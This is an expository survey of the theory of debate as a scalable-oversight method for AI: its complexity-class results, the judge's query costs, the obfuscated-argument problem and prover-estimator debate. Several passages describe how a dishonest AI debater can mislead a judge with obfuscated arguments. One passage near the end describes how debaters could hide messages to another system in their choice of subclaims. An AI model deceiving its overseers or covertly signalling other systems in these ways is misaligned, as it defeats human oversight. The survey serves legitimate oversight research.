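The same halving works for counting. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, use the false claim that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight). Suppose Alice says that five of them are at most 10 and four are larger. Bob disputes the five. Alice then says that three of those are at most 5 and two are from 6 to 10, and Bob disputes the two. She says that one is from 6 to 8 and the other is 9 or 10, and Bob disputes the second. When she names 9, the judge finds that it is 3 × 3, so it isn't prime. Until then the judge only had to check that the parts added up. Counting the primes of up to 100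 bits would take about 100 rounds, whereas the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{50}$ steps.

Feigenbaum's survey also covers games in which Bob flips coins instead of arguing. These games still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, so in the classical theory a judge who asks random questions doesn't need an opposing debater. That result can fail when the judge consults an oracle.

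### Private messages and separate copies

In all these games both debaters see every move. If the judge passes messages privately, a debater may have to answer without knowing what the other has said, which makes lying harder. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied such games in 1997. With one round of private messages, the judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the judge can decide exactly those in EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) credits the upper limit to fast algorithms for solving zero-sum games and the matching lower limit to Feige and Kilian.

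Barnes and colleagues arrived at a related idea because the dishonest side kept winning their debates through vague wording. In the example with the primes, the dishonest debater says that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". That is true only if the range includes 5, which has already been counted among the primes up to 5; otherwise, 7 is the only one. A debater who hears the objection before settling on a meaning can choose whichever one escapes it.

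Their remedy is to put the question to a copy of the debater, restored from the moment before the objection. The copies cannot communicate, so the one that answers doesn't know which meaning would help. Whichever meaning it chooses, part of the argument fails, and the honest debater can attack that part. If the copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge.

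In complexity theory this helps when the memory of a computation is too large to write out. Alice can then give only a vague description of its state at the halfway point. After a couple of rounds, exponentially many versions of that state may fit the start and exponentially many others may fit the end, though none fits both, so Bob cannot say which half is wrong.

Bob can ask copies of Alice for the contents of one memory cell at one moment. If the copies answer consistently, Alice has in effect fixed a complete record of the computation at the outset. If the result is false, the record contains a wrong step. Bob knows how the copies would answer, so he steers the debate towards that step, and the judge reads the few cells involved in it. If Alice changes one of them at the last moment, Bob quotes what her copies said about it.

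Barnes and colleagues state that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same classes. Questioning witnesses separately was already known to be this powerful. According to *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015), two cooperating provers and one round are enough for NEXP. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (1995), Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor studied debates whose players may forget earlier rounds. They showed that the judge can decide exactly the problems in NEXP when only the player arguing for the claim forgets, which puts that player in much the same position as a restored copy.

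The result depends on isolating the copies as well as on the judge. If the wording of Bob's question reveals which half he plans to attack, a copy can adapt its answer, so its answers no longer form a fixed record.

### How many bits the judge must read

A debate with polynomially many moves may still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a measure of how much of a debate the judge has to read.

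They consider a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ of $n$ bits and returns 0 or 1. Alice argues for 0 and Bob for 1. They take turns writing single bits, $\alpha_1, \beta_1, \ldots, \alpha_k, \beta_k$. The judge $M$ then reads some bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each location in the light of the bits read so far, and gives a verdict. The debater with the right answer must always be able to win:

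$$f(x)=1:\quad \forall\alpha_1\,\exists\beta_1\cdots\forall\alpha_k\,\exists\beta_k:\ M(x,\alpha,\beta)=1$$

$$f(x)=0:\quad \exists\alpha_1\,\forall\beta_1\cdots\exists\alpha_k\,\forall\beta_k:\ M(x,\alpha,\beta)=0$$

The debate query complexity of $f$, written $DQC(f)$, is the smallest number of bits that a judge in such a protocol has to read in the worst case. This number includes bits of both the input and the transcript.

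For most functions of interest, this number is at least $\log_2 n$. A judge who reads three bits starts at one fixed location, goes on to one of two and finishes at one of four, so the judge could only ever read seven locations. With $\ell$ reads there are at most $2^\ell - 1$. Suppose that $f$ depends on every bit of the input, as it does when the question is whether the number of ones is odd. If the judge could never read some input bit, flipping that bit could change the right answer without changing the verdict on any transcript. The locations the judge could read must therefore include all $n$ input bits. For a million bits, the judge needs at least 20 reads.

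### Cross-examining a circuit

The upper bound comes from writing the computation of $f$ as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$DQC(f) \le \log_2(\text{number of gates}) + 3.$$

The protocol is cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output Alice gave for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. Bob wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs. He also wins if he points to the final gate and its output is 1, because Alice is supposed to defend an output of 0. Otherwise, Alice wins.

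The rules for the ward can be written as a circuit of five gates. Gate 1 checks the morning, gate 2 the evening and gate 3 the budget. Gate 4 outputs 1 if gates 1 and 2 both do, and gate 5 outputs 1 if gates 3 and 4 both do. Suppose the manager has booked the agency nurse, the regular nurse is sick and the reserve is coming. The plan meets every requirement, so all five gates output 1, but Alice claims that the answer is 0.

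She has to write 0 for gate 5. If she reports the other gates truthfully, gate 5 is wrong, because two ones should give a one. She can hide this by writing 0 for gate 4, but then gate 4 doesn't follow from gates 1 and 2. She can push the lie back further by writing 0 for gate 1, but the judge can read the inputs to gate 1 directly and see that the agency nurse is booked. Bob can point to the lie wherever she puts it. If the answer really is 0 and Alice writes every gate correctly, there is no error for him to point to.

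The protocol wastes effort on a circuit this small. Bob needs three bits to name one of five gates, so the judge reads 3 + 3 = 6 bits, although the whole input has only three. The protocol becomes useful for larger circuits. For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, a little over a million, the judge reads at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol with a much shorter transcript for circuits with few layers. The debaters start at the final gate and work back towards the input. At an "and" gate that should output 0, Alice points to an input she says is 0. At an "or" gate, Bob points to an input he says is 1. The judge follows this path and reads the input bit at its end, reading one more bit in total than there are layers. A tree of alternating "and" and "or" gates over 1,024 input bits has ten layers and 1,023 gates. The judge reads 11 bits instead of 13, and the debaters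 write 10 bits instead of more than a thousand.

### From circuits to every debate

Nobody knows a small circuit for many of the problems in PSPACE, but cross-examination still helps because the debaters can apply it to the judge's computation. They first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the original judge would have computed a verdict from the transcript, and Bob points to one gate. The new judge checks only that gate. If the original judge's circuit has $m$ gates, the new judge reads at most $\log_2 m + 3$ bits, which is at most a constant times $\log n$ when the original judge runs in polynomial time.

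Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the converse as well, which gives the equality

$$\mathrm{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \le O(\log n)\}.$$

The suffix "/poly" means that the computation may use a hint of polynomial length. All inputs of the same length share one hint, which need not be computable. The proof of the converse starts from a judge who reads at most $a\log_2 n$ bits and so can reach fewer than $n^a$ locations. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge never reads, which leaves a transcript of polynomial length. The hint is a table of where the judge looks next after each sequence of bits.

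Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for an input of a million bits the judge needs "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. That figure is the lower bound, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$ is about 19.9. The upper bound depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. If $n$ is the number of input bits, the bound is about 23 queries for a circuit with $n$ gates, 43 for $n^2$ gates ($2 \times 19.9 + 3$), and 63 for $n^3$ gates. These bounds are still small and don't depend on the debaters' own computation, but 43 is about twice the stated figure.

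Proving that a particular problem needs many more than 20 reads would be very hard. A proof that a function in NP has a debate query complexity of at least $\log_2 n + 6$, roughly 26 for a million bits, would also prove that no circuit with fewer than $8n$ gates computes it. When the paper appeared, the best lower bound on circuit size for any explicit function was about $5n$.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a judge who flips on the order of $\log n$ coins can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, no matter how long it is. This count excludes the judge's reads of the input, and the judge may accept a false claim with some fixed probability. The debaters also have to write their moves in an error-correcting code that spreads each one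 over many bits, so that a few random reads are likely to expose a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that coin flips save few reads when reads of the input count, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least $\log_2 n - 3$ reads, or 17 when $n$ is a million.

### What the count leaves out

For a circuit of $n^2$ gates and an input of a million bits, the judge reads only 43 bits, but Alice writes a trillion bits, about 125 gigabytes, and Bob has to find a faulty gate among them. Debate query complexity leaves out Alice's and Bob's work. That is reasonable if computing power is plentiful and the judge's time is scarce, but somebody still has to store the transcript and let the judge look up any part of it.

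The judge also has to know the circuit. When Bob points to gate 412,007, the judge must know what kind of gate it is and which two bits feed into it. A wiring list for a million gates takes more than 40 million bits, and reading them doesn't add to the query count. If the circuit follows a regular pattern, a short program can work out the wiring. A person who judges a legal opinion has no wiring diagram, and neither does an AI judge whose verdict comes from a neural network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens to the query count when the debaters can't use the judge's structure.

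The input bits must also be genuine, because a judge can't settle a debate about a coin toss, for example, if nobody shows the coin. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could reveal small parts of a question too large to read, such as a few pixels of a huge photograph, but only if they can't lie about what they reveal.

The number of bits read also doesn't show how long a person would need to judge the debate. Of the 23 bits read for a million gates, 20 only spell out Bob's pointer, which a person could read at a glance as a line number. Checking the disputed step would take longer. In the theorem, that step combines two bits by a fixed rule, but in a research report, checking it might mean deciding whether a sample was large enough to support a conclusion.

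Like other soundness guarantees, the bound assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. A judge who read each bit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 23 right about 79% of the time and all 43 about 65% of the time. Errors in reading Bob's pointer tend to favour Alice, because a judge who misreads one bit looks at the wrong gate, probably finds it in order, and declares her the winner even if she lied. Repeating the debate with other judges would help against random errors, but not against a misconception they all share.

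*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for such mistakes in its guarantees. Each application must supply two numbers for every round: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The proofs about debate in effect set the second number to zero. That number can't be derived from a theorem, so it has to be measured by watching people judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a related suggestion by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

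Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and, apart from a small experiment with pictures of digits, leave the testing to others. They treat their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as one that experiments must establish for each setting. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and doesn't show whether training can produce anything close to them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it tempting to infer from the theorem that a person could supervise AI systems that solve problems in PSPACE, and argues that any study of such oversight should centre on learning.

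Perfect play can require an enormous amount of computation. To choose her first move in a game of 100 moves, Alice may have to search a large part of the $2^{100}$ possible games, and Bob may need a similar search to refute her. If neither can do this, a debater can win with a false argument because nobody finds the flaw.

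## Proofs about debate when the debaters are limited too

The proof that debate reaches PSPACE relies on a debater who always knows which half of a false argument contains the mistake. A real debater, human or AI, may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can exploit this. They call it the obfuscated argument problem, and they had no fix for it.

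### Physics debates between people

The debaters argued about physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One side defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano added a screening test. It admitted people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but needed the debaters' help with the physics.

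In free discussion the dishonest side could dodge questions and change the subject, so the debates followed strict rules. In each round the debaters broke the question into subquestions with answers, and each could propose different answers to the other's subquestions. The debate then moved to one disputed subquestion, and whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater lost a small part of their score for choosing the next subquestion, to stop the dishonest side from asking the same question forever. Cross-examination calls for a copy of the debater, and a person can't be copied, so one substitute was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

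Barnes and Christiano also needed a scoring rule that didn't reward overconfidence. Suppose an honest debater correctly gives each step a 98% chance of being right, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose probability is closer to the outcome wins each step, the dishonest one wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored probabilities by how much evidence the outcome provided for one debater over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points over the 98 steps that are right and loses about 10.6 on the two that are wrong.

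None of this stopped a dishonest debater from presenting a long argument with a few wrong steps, without knowing which steps were wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument existed for every physics question they studied. Nobody could tell early on which branch contained the mistake, and the only evident way to find it was to check every step. The judge couldn't recognize these arguments by their length, because honest arguments were long too. Two arguments that the researchers wrote out had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is hard without knowing the physics.

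Barnes and Christiano's work is good evidence that the problem arises when capable people argue in ordinary language, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. They don't report how many debates they ran or how often the judges were right, and they hadn't tested systematically whether other experts could find the flaws. The advantage was also less clear in unstructured debates, where a dishonest debater had many other tricks.

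### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can establish that a number is composite without finding its factors. To defend the test, the honest debater proves a lemma and proves that the lemma makes the test reliable.

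The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors. If the debate moves to one of the ranges, the dishonest debater splits it again. The smaller factor lies below $2^{1024}$, so about a thousand halvings would reduce the debate to a single number, which the judge could check with one division. But that check would expose the false claim only if the honest debater had chosen a range containing a factor every time, and anyone who could do that could factor RSA-2048.

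*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring. If somebody factored RSA-2048, the argument would still work with a large enough product of two other primes.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint, claiming that some step in the proof about the primality test must be wrong but that it's impossible to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that errors in such a proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find an error is evidence that the proof is correct. In the physics debates, they saw no such difference for the honest debater to point to.

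### What the judge sees

Suppose the judge thinks an argument of 10,000 steps is equally likely to have no wrong steps or exactly one. The judge checks 100 steps at random and finds no error. That result is certain if the argument is sound and 99% likely if it isn't, so the probability of an error falls only from 50% to 49.7%. To lower it much further, the judge would have to check most of the argument.

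Random checking works better when a claim is robust, meaning that a few errors wouldn't overturn it. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 5% of the steps were wrong, 100 random checks of an argument for a false conclusion would miss every error less than 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust large arguments only when random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because its conclusion is robust. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

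An honest debater might know that an argument is suspicious and still be unable to convince the judge. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that a certain approach will turn messy, but this feeling comes from experience and has no steps that a judge could check. The judge also cannot require debaters to argue the way they reached their beliefs, because honest experts use shortcuts too and have to replace them with longer arguments for a lay audience.

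Amplification has the same weakness. Someone can split a question into parts that the AI helpers can't answer, and a judge may not be able to distinguish this split from a good one without working through the whole tree of questions.

### Why polynomial-time debaters lead to MA

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which a judge can check from a single message. This is far less than the judge could establish if the debaters had unlimited computing power, when the limit is PSPACE or NEXP.

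If an honest opponent can refute any false claim in polynomial time, a judge who also has polynomial time could follow the opponent's procedure without the opponent. The prover would send whatever solution or hint the argument needs, and the judge would simulate both sides of the debate and see who won. The opponent can therefore save the judge a great deal of work, but can't enable the judge to check any new class of claims.

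This restriction is severe for human experts. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they can support with a written argument that a layperson could verify at every step. Still, MA includes many claims that matter in practice, such as the claim that a proposed plan will work, provided that somebody can write out the full justification.

### Writing the whole argument out

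*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) aims to save the judge work within that limit. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. One of the paper's examples is a legal contract drafted by an AI, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars.

Suppose the contract has 400 clauses and the instructions are to check every pair for a conflict. There are 79,800 pairs, so at two minutes each a lawyer would need 2,660 hours. In the debate, one AI system, Alice, goes through all the pairs, predicts what a lawyer would say about each, and writes down her predictions and the final verdict. The other, Bob, does the same work and compares the results. If he finds a wrong entry, he points to it, and a lawyer spends two minutes checking that one pair.

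This is again the cross-examination of a circuit, with some of the gates replaced by questions to people, but the theorem requires something different of the debaters. If $T$ is the number of steps in the instructions, each honest debater needs time on the order of $T\log T$, and the judge makes a constant number of queries to human judgement however large $T$ is. An honest debater who does this much work always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

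Obfuscation fails because Alice doesn't choose how to break up the problem. The instructions fix what every line must contain, so Bob can work out each line himself and compare it with Alice's to find an error. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 wouldn't work here, because Alice would have to write down an entry for every candidate factor, and there are far too many.

During training, the debaters predict human answers from what they have already learned, and only the judge's question goes to a real person. After training, nobody consults a person, and the user relies on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

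Alice can also supply the plan herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice proposes a method for reviewing the studies and justifies each part of it. The fixed instructions then require her to check every step of the justification and carry out the plan. This covers the problems in NP and MA when the check may include questions to people.

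In every version, somebody must be able to write out a polynomial-length transcript that a patient human could check from beginning to end. In the later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original form of debate, she had to explain only the part that Bob questioned.

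### When people disagree about a step

Two lawyers may disagree about whether two clauses conflict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also treat each human answer as random, with some probability that a person will say yes. At each step Alice states this probability. She and Bob then each contribute a random number, and they combine the two so that neither can control the result. The combined number determines whether the transcript records a yes or a no. Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. If he does, the judge puts the question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. If he never does, the last line of the transcript is the verdict.

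The number of people the judge must ask depends on how sensitive the verdict is. The instructions are $K$-Lipschitz if changing every probability by at most some amount changes the probability of the final verdict by at most $K$ times as much. The protocol sets $d = 150K$, rounded up, and draws this many samples:

$$r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100.$$

For $K = 1$, $d$ is 150 and $r$ is about 19.9 million. Alice loses if her figure is off by $1/(4d)$ or more, which is a sixth of a percentage point. For example, she would lose if she said that 75% of raters would find a flaw in one of the caffeine studies and 74.8% did.

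At one minute each, 19.9 million judgements would take 166 years of full-time work. A judge would do better to ignore the debate and have people carry out the instructions directly, unless the instructions called for more than about 20 million judgements. Carrying them out directly would also be more reliable, since the instructions give the right verdict with probability above 2/3 and the theorem guarantees only 3/5 for the debate. Reducing the debate's error to 1% by majority vote would take more than 100 repetitions.

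The theorem's "constant" is therefore constant only in that it doesn't grow with the length of the instructions. The proof uses a loose inequality, and substituting a standard sharper one (Hoeffding's) reduces the count to about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean with different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. The judge doesn't ask anyone unless Bob disputes a step.

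Sensitive instructions require many more samples, because $r$ grows with the square of $K$. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if each of its 1,000 clauses is, and every reader would approve every clause. If the chance of approval fell to 99.9% per clause, the chance that all of them passed would be only 37%. Here $K$ is about 1,000, and the formula gives 20 trillion samples. Having several readers vote on each clause would lower $K$ considerably, as long as most readers agreed.

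The debaters must estimate the same probabilities at every step. With $K = 1$ and 1,000 steps, an honest debater may have to predict human answers about 50 billion times. The theorem assumes these predictions are accurate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debaters with only approximate knowledge of human judgement could succeed.

### Betting against an estimate

Prover–estimator debate, first published in 2025, tries to bring back the short debate that follows a single branch, without requiring anyone to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into $q$ subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. In the original debates, Bob had to choose which subclaim to examine, and obfuscation worked because he couldn't tell which one was flawed.

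For example, Alice might support a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, when neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the claim is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent because he also says that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice has to bet against one of his estimates. If she says that 90% is too low and the debate ends there, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

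With $q$ subclaims, Bob's estimate for a true subclaim is off by $1/q$. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate is off by at most $1/q^2$. She knows that his estimates are slightly wrong, but she gains very little from knowing this because the rewards are proportional to the size of the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to every strategy Alice might use. Bob's estimates only have to be indistinguishable from the truth for Alice, meaning that no test she could carry out would tell them from the real answers by more than a small margin, on average over the questions. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a test can tell his estimates from the real answers by more than that margin, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. Only a limited number of adjustments are possible before no such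 test remains.

Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would still have to find one.

### Arguments that survive small errors

An honest Alice has a harder task than before, since Bob can try the same reply against a true claim. Suppose she supports a true claim with 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob says the claim is false because exactly one subclaim is false, and he gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is nearly correct, so Alice can gain very little by betting against any of them, even though together they imply that her claim is false.

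Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. Suppose that somebody replaces the true answers to the subclaims with random ones, each of which is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and however the errors are related,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion comes out wrong}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies have found effective. With twelve studies, eight are favourable, and the majority disappears if two of those eight are wrong. If the two are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 probability of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so $\rho = 4$. If the conclusion had needed all twelve studies to be favourable, and they were, a single error would have been enough to overturn it, and $\rho$ would have been 12.

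The earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the definition now uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone.

If the argument is stable, an honest Alice can always pick the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong. Bob must then either keep giving false estimates until a person judges the last one, or give accurate estimates in some round and contradict his previous one. The rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so whenever Alice catches him, she wins back more than she has lost.

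If no stable argument is available, Bob wins. The protocol is still sound, because Alice can't gain from false claims, but it is no longer complete, so the judge will reject some claims that both debaters know are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable within their protocol, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. A long mathematical proof can be unstable, for example, because one wrong step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might require a Lean proof for each mathematical subclaim and use estimates for the rest.

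Alice must also know the correct answers to her own subclaims. Irving stresses this condition because it rules out an easy way of achieving stability. Algebraic methods can restate a problem so that it has as much independent evidence as desired, but Alice might then be unable to answer the new questions.

### The costs that remain

The table compares four kinds of argument, each with a three-level debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that with three levels, on the order of $\rho^3$ debates are enough for a useful training signal. The last column gives the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, which appears in their bound on Bob's size because he must assign a probability to every combination of answers.

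| Argument | $q$ | $\rho$ | $\rho^3$ | $q\,2^{3q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three true subclaims, all needed | 3 | 3 | 27 | 1,536 |
| Three true subclaims, any two sufficient | 3 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1,536 |
| Twelve true subclaims, all needed | 12 | 12 | 1,728 | 825 billion |
| Twelve subclaims, eight true, majority needed | 12 | 4 | 64 | 825 billion |

When every subclaim is needed, $\rho$ equals $q$, and the debates are no better than choosing subclaims at random. Spare evidence reduces the number of debates, but adding subclaims to provide it soon makes Bob enormous. The best case in the table has a few subclaims, and not all of them are needed.

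Even there, the guarantee may require a very large Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that once training has converged, Alice answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\epsilon$. For 95% accuracy, $\epsilon$ is 1%, and the bound on Bob's size in the second row is then about 3.5 billion times the length of the question, times an unspecified constant. Bob may also consult Alice's own procedure at each step. This is an upper bound, and a trained Bob might need far less.

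The conditions on the questions are also strict. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, 95% accuracy requires that at most one question in 25,600 lack a stable argument, and that Alice not know the answers she needs on at most one in 25,600. The theorem also assumes that Bob has found nearly his best response to Alice's current strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

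This protocol is a way to train an AI to answer honestly, but it is less useful than the earlier protocols to a judge who wants to settle one particular question. The theorem shows that answering correctly is Alice's best policy on average over many questions. In a single debate, the payoff is only loosely related to whether she was right, so the judge can't use it to determine the correct answer.

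### What a safety case would still need

Researchers disagree about how much such protocols could achieve with AI systems far more capable than people. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 public debate on scalable oversight between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, and Geoffrey Irving. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions probably could not align such systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

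In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), Irving had helped to set out what the optimistic case would require. The paper outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Hilton and colleagues say that, besides its own rules, debate would need guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. With all of these, they argue, debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding an AI for what people actually want.

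Exploration matters because a debater can't learn a winning reply that it never tries during training. If Bob never learned to give sensible estimates, Alice would still benefit from obfuscation.

Prover–estimator debate only partly solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. It removes the dishonest debater's advantage, but the judge still cannot confirm true claims that have no stable argument. How much this matters depends on how many important claims have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stable arguments in fields that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as empirical science and law, but regard the question as open for messier debates.

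Human input may be the hardest of the three to guarantee, because judges may share a misconception. If they all believed in Newtonian mechanics, for example, they would answer most everyday questions about motion correctly but be wrong about how fast clocks run on satellites. A dishonest debater could win by steering the argument towards those clocks, however carefully everyone followed the rules. A protocol might guard against this by reporting uncertainty when a debate leads judges to questions unlike those they are known to answer reliably. That would protect the judge from a wrong verdict but leave the question unanswered. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could tolerate a judge who is wrong about a limited set of questions, and the 2026 paper still lists systematic human error as unsolved.

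That paper also raises the possibility of debaters hiding information in their choice of subclaims. There are usually many acceptable ways to break up a claim, and a judge who checks only whether the subclaims are true won't notice if the choice of breakdown carries a message to another system.

The proofs also assume that the judge can decide the last, smallest question, which a weak judge may not be able to do. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on their baselines only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. We don't yet know from experiments how often obfuscated arguments would defeat a judge who is capable enough. According to Irving, the experiments that followed the original work have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and he hopes to see more debates with human participants and datasets designed to provoke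 it.

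## Proofs about checking a single AI that nobody opposes

In a debate, a second AI looks for a flaw in the first AI's argument and shows it to the judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this: both AIs have a reason to argue properly, they are equally capable, and one of them is truthful. A judge who doesn't know whether to trust any of the available models can't rely on these assumptions. The classical theory of interactive proofs needs only one prover and assumes nothing about its honesty, but its most powerful results fail when the computation includes questions to people.

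### Why the classical proofs break down

IP is the class of claims that a polynomial-time judge can check by asking one untrusted prover random questions. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP equals PSPACE, which is also the class of claims that such a judge can check through debate. The proof converts logical formulas into algebraic expressions.

Take the claim that exactly three of the four ways to set $x$ and $y$ to 0 or 1 make "$x$ or $y$" true. The expression $g(x,y) = x + y - xy$ equals 1 when "$x$ or $y$" is true and 0 when it is false, so the claim is that the four values of $g$ add up to 3. The prover adds up the two values of $y$ and sends the result as a formula in $x$:

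$$p(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x + 1.$$

The judge confirms that $p(0) + p(1) = 3$, picks a random number, say 5, and asks the prover to justify $p(5) = 6$. The prover sends $g(5,y) = 5 - 4y$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6. The judge picks another random number, 7, and calculates without help that $5 - 4 \cdot 7$ and $g(5,7)$ are both −23.

A prover who claimed that the count was four would have to send a different line, because $p(0) + p(1)$ is 3. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at a random number the false line almost certainly gives a false value, which the prover has to defend in the next round. The judge catches the lie by computing $g$ directly. With 100 variables this takes 100 rounds, even though the sum has $2^{100}$ terms.

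The last step needs the value of $g$ at 5 and 7, which are not truth values. The judge can calculate it because $g$ is a formula. Suppose instead that $g$ is a lawyer's opinion of a contract with or without each of two clauses. The lawyer has an opinion on each of the four versions, but no version corresponds to the values 5 and 7. Guan and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if somebody extends the oracle to such values, but that it doesn't hold for every oracle as it stands.

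The proof for debate has no such step. The debaters keep halving the computation until their disagreement is about a single step, and if that step is a question to the lawyer, the judge asks the lawyer. Debate therefore reaches PSPACE whatever the oracle is. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has argued that a result about interactive proofs must hold for any oracle to be relevant to AI safety.

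Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can fill the gap for arbitrary computations, and Chen and colleagues explain the idea. Suppose an AI asks people 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer changes the report. A judge who repeats 100 of the questions has a 1% chance of checking the one answer the AI falsified, and the other answers give no hint of where it is. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest opponent would point to that answer, and the judge would repeat only that question. Without an opponent, efficient checking remains impossible even if the judge needs protection only from provers with limited computing power.

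### How many random checks are enough

Random checks still work when enough of the steps are wrong. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are wrong, one random pick misses with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. If the judge picks $n$ times, allowing repeats, the probability that every pick misses is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

To bring this down to 5%, the judge needs about $3/\varepsilon$ picks. For an argument of 10,000 steps, the exact numbers are:

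| Wrong steps out of 10,000 | Picks needed for at most a 5% chance of missing them all |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 |
| 1,250 | 23 |
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 299 |
| 10 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 29,956 |

Only the fraction matters. If one step in eight is wrong, 23 picks are enough for an argument of 10,000 steps or of ten million. (For an argument of eight steps, reading it is quicker.)

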